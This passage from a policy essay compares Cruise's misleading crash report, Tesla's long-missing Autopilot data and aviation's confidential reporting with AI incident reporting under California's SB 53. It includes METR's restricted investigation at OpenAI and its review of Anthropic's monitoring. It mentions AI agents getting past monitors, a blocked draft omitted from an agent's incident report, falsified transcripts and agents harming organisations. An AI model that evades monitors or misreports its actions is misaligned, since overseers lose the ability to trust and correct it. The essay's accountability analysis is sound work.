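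The written reports are harder to excuse. The crash-reporting order required Cruise to describe the crash to NHTSA. Cruise's first report said that the other car hit the woman, the Cruise car braked and made contact with her, and an ambulance took her away. Neither that report nor the follow-up ten days after the crash mentioned that the Cruise car then moved again to pull over. Each statement in the first report could be true, but a reader would conclude that the car had stopped and stayed where it was, and would see no reason to look for a fault in the software that made it pull over.

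California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. The company later paid $112,500 to the state's Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million under an agreement with NHTSA. In November 2024 it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. These payments total about $2.1 million. Losing the permits cost Cruise far more, because it could no longer run its business in San Francisco, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

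Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. It did not conclude that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive the regulators. This is consistent with the prosecutors' case, which concerned the company's false report. The motive made little difference to regulators at first, because an omission affects their decisions in the same way whether or not it is deliberate.

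NHTSA could have spotted the gap by checking whether the report accounted for the final state of the scene. The woman ended up under a car about 20 feet from where it had first stopped, and the events in the report could not have put her there. The same check works for the office agent. If its incident report starts with the approved second draft, the reader should ask why there was a second draft.

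### The crash file in *Benavides v. Tesla*

Cruise left a known fact out of its report. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the dispute was over whether an important record existed at all.

In April 2019 a Tesla Model S, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on, ran past the end of a road in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the parked vehicle. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone and had a foot on the accelerator.

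According to forensic evidence at the trial, the car bundled its video and sensor data into a single file, uploaded the file to Tesla within about three minutes, and then deleted its own copy. Tesla told the plaintiffs for years that it couldn't find this data. A police investigator testified that he had worded his written request as a Tesla lawyer advised, and the request didn't cover the Autopilot data.

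The plaintiffs' experts eventually examined the car's Autopilot computer. They recovered traces of the deleted file, including evidence that Tesla's servers had received it, and Tesla then located its copy. Its lawyers described the earlier failure as a mistake and denied hiding anything. They also pointed out that the data helped Tesla by confirming that the driver had been pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs used the same data to argue that Autopilot had detected the obstacle and failed to warn the driver.

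In August 2025 a federal jury put the damages at about $129 million and held Tesla responsible for a third of them, roughly $43 million. It added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. In February 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict. The verdict concerned the design of Autopilot and Tesla's warnings about it, so it doesn't establish that Tesla withheld the file on purpose.

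The experts succeeded because the car had kept both the data and a record of the upload. Anyone told that a log doesn't exist should therefore ask for a list of the records the system creates, showing where it sends them and who can delete them. For the office agent, this list would include the harness's transcripts, the mail server's log and the model provider's copy. If the company says it has no record of the blocked draft, an investigator can look for a receipt or a gap in the numbering before accepting the answer.

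The case also shows the problem with depending on whoever holds the only copy of the data. The plaintiffs needed years of litigation and a forensic examination to get a file that Tesla had received within minutes of the crash. A rule requiring the company to preserve crash data and give a copy to the people affected would have been far cheaper for everyone.

### Access for outside investigators

Most victims can't hire forensic experts, and most regulators don't have enough of them. Outside groups therefore do some of the checking, but their access usually depends on the company they are checking.

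METR had six days on site at OpenAI, and OpenAI had the right to redact METR's report. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited the investigation to events from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, METR also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how extensive the security failures were, or how effectively OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem.

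Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but that their report barely touched on OpenAI's organisational failures. His objection is fair, because the investigation's terms excluded what a regulator would most want to know, which is who had seen the warnings and why nobody acted on them. An investigation with that scope can't clear the company, however careful it is.

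In METR's defence, its critics know about the restrictions because it published them. Its report also contained facts that OpenAI did not acknowledge in its own documents, such as the falsified transcripts. If METR had refused the terms, the public would probably have had only OpenAI's account. The remedy is to give someone else access that the company can't limit. Under the EU regulation reproduced by EUR-Lex, the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model, and it sets the conditions of access.

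In October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

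METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much, even if everything in that report was accurate.

Companies often have good reasons to withhold details. For example, describing how an agent got past a monitor could help others do the same. But an outside reader who has seen the withheld material can say how it affected their judgement without revealing it, as METR did when it indicated which way the withheld examples had moved its judgement. SB 53 already makes developers describe and justify redactions in the documents it requires them to publish, and keep the unredacted information for five years. A small further step would be to have an independent reader state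 whether the redacted parts make the developer look better or worse.

### Mandatory reports and confidential ones

If the complaint is accurate, the difference between 80 incidents and 27 is a strong argument for mandatory reporting. So is the fact that some companies have disclosed nothing, because without a duty to report, outsiders cannot tell whether those companies had no incidents or did not disclose them. A voluntary system also penalises the more open companies, because their published counts look worse.

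The main worry is that penalties make people less candid. California sued a company that had published far more about its failures than the law required, and lawyers elsewhere may advise their clients to publish less. They may also advise clients to search less for failures, since a company can't report what it hasn't found. Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more useful to the state than anything it would receive under SB 53.

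In an invented example, reporting an incident publicly would cost a company $10 million in lawsuits and lost customers. If the company conceals the incident, there is a 20% chance that someone finds out, and it then loses the same $10 million plus a $1 million fine, the most that SB 53 allows for one violation. Concealment therefore costs $2.2 million on average (0.2 × 11), so a company that cared only about money would conceal the incident. Public reporting would become cheaper if the fine alone rose above $40 million, or if the chance of discovery alone rose above about 91%. But if the company could report in confidence at a cost of $1 million, reporting would be cheaper than concealment even with the existing fine.

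SB 53 partly follows this approach. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes a portal through which developers and members of the public can submit incident reports confidentially. However, the law's reporting provisions don't bar the state from using a report against the developer, and they allow officials to pass reports to other agencies, so a cautious lawyer would treat a report as evidence.

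Aviation has dealt with this problem for half a century. In December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Washington misunderstood a clearance to descend, and the plane hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Some weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

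The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA took over the collection of reports. Its staff remove names and other identifying details before sharing a report. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, even if the FAA learns of the violation another way. The programme has since received more than two million reports, and publishes them in a searchable database.

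This protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, and operators must still notify accident investigators immediately of any crash and of certain serious incidents. Aviation therefore uses mandatory reporting for events that are serious and hard to hide, and confidential reporting for mistakes that would otherwise stay unknown. Because the confidential reports are voluntary, they can't show how common a mistake is.

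In aviation, individual pilots and controllers usually report to NASA, while SB 53 makes the AI company report. The company decides what counts as discovery and what goes into the description, and its lawyers may review both before it reports. Individual employees would be better placed to report what the company overlooked, such as the internet access that an OpenAI team noticed in May. California's law protects some employees who report serious risks, but they still have to accuse their employer, which is a much bigger step than filing a routine note about a near miss.

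A sensible system for AI would copy both parts of the aviation model. Developers would have to report serious incidents, including successful break-ins where nobody was hurt, and would face heavy penalties for leaving out facts they knew. Cruise's fines, for example, punished its incomplete reports more than the crash. Developers and their staff could report near misses confidentially and would be protected if they did so promptly and honestly. Other companies would receive the findings with names removed. Developers would still have to directly tell any organisation that an agent had harmed.

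NASA suited its role because it had technical expertise but no power over anyone's licence. A regulator such as California's attorney general would not suit the same role, because it has the power to punish. METR has the expertise and no power to punish, but it depends on developers for access to their systems, so employees might doubt that it would keep their names from a company that asked who had made a report.
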